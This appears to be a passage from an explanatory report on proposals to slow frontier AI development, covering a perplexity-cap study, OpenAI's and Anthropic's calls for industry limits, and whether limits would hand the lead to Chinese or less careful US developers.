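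*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) uses models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

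Pachocki conceded that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In a race where a small lead almost decides the outcome, that could make every developer hurry. The benefit probably outweighs the danger here, since competitors can already compare released models and nobody can check a shared limit without shared measurements. Sam Altman endorsed the idea, and he and Brockman published their proposal for flexible limits a few hours after Amodei's essay on 30 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Each company has called for its own version of common rules, and no other developer appears to have accepted either.

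### Would limits reward the least careful?

Critics of slowing down argue that if the most careful companies hold back, less careful ones will take the lead. They usually have China in mind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. Chinese companies train on the output of American models, copy proven methods, and sometimes obtain secrets. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would have nothing new to learn from in the meantime, so the gap might hardly change.

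The argument is weaker for delays in training, because they slow the American companies themselves. According to ChinaTalk, limits on computing or on using AI for AI research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. These are one newsletter's estimates, and they depend on China remaining short of advanced chips.

The objection is stronger for rivals within the United States, which can buy the same chips and hire the same people. If Anthropic and OpenAI both waited 90 days and Google, Meta and xAI did not, Google could be ahead by the end of the wait, because its newest model was only four points behind Anthropic's best in November. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat as well, but he warns that this depends on how the prize is divided.

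A common limit would therefore have to cover every developer near the frontier, and Amodei wants Congress to impose one. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI, but the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections may lead to new attempts to legislate, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.
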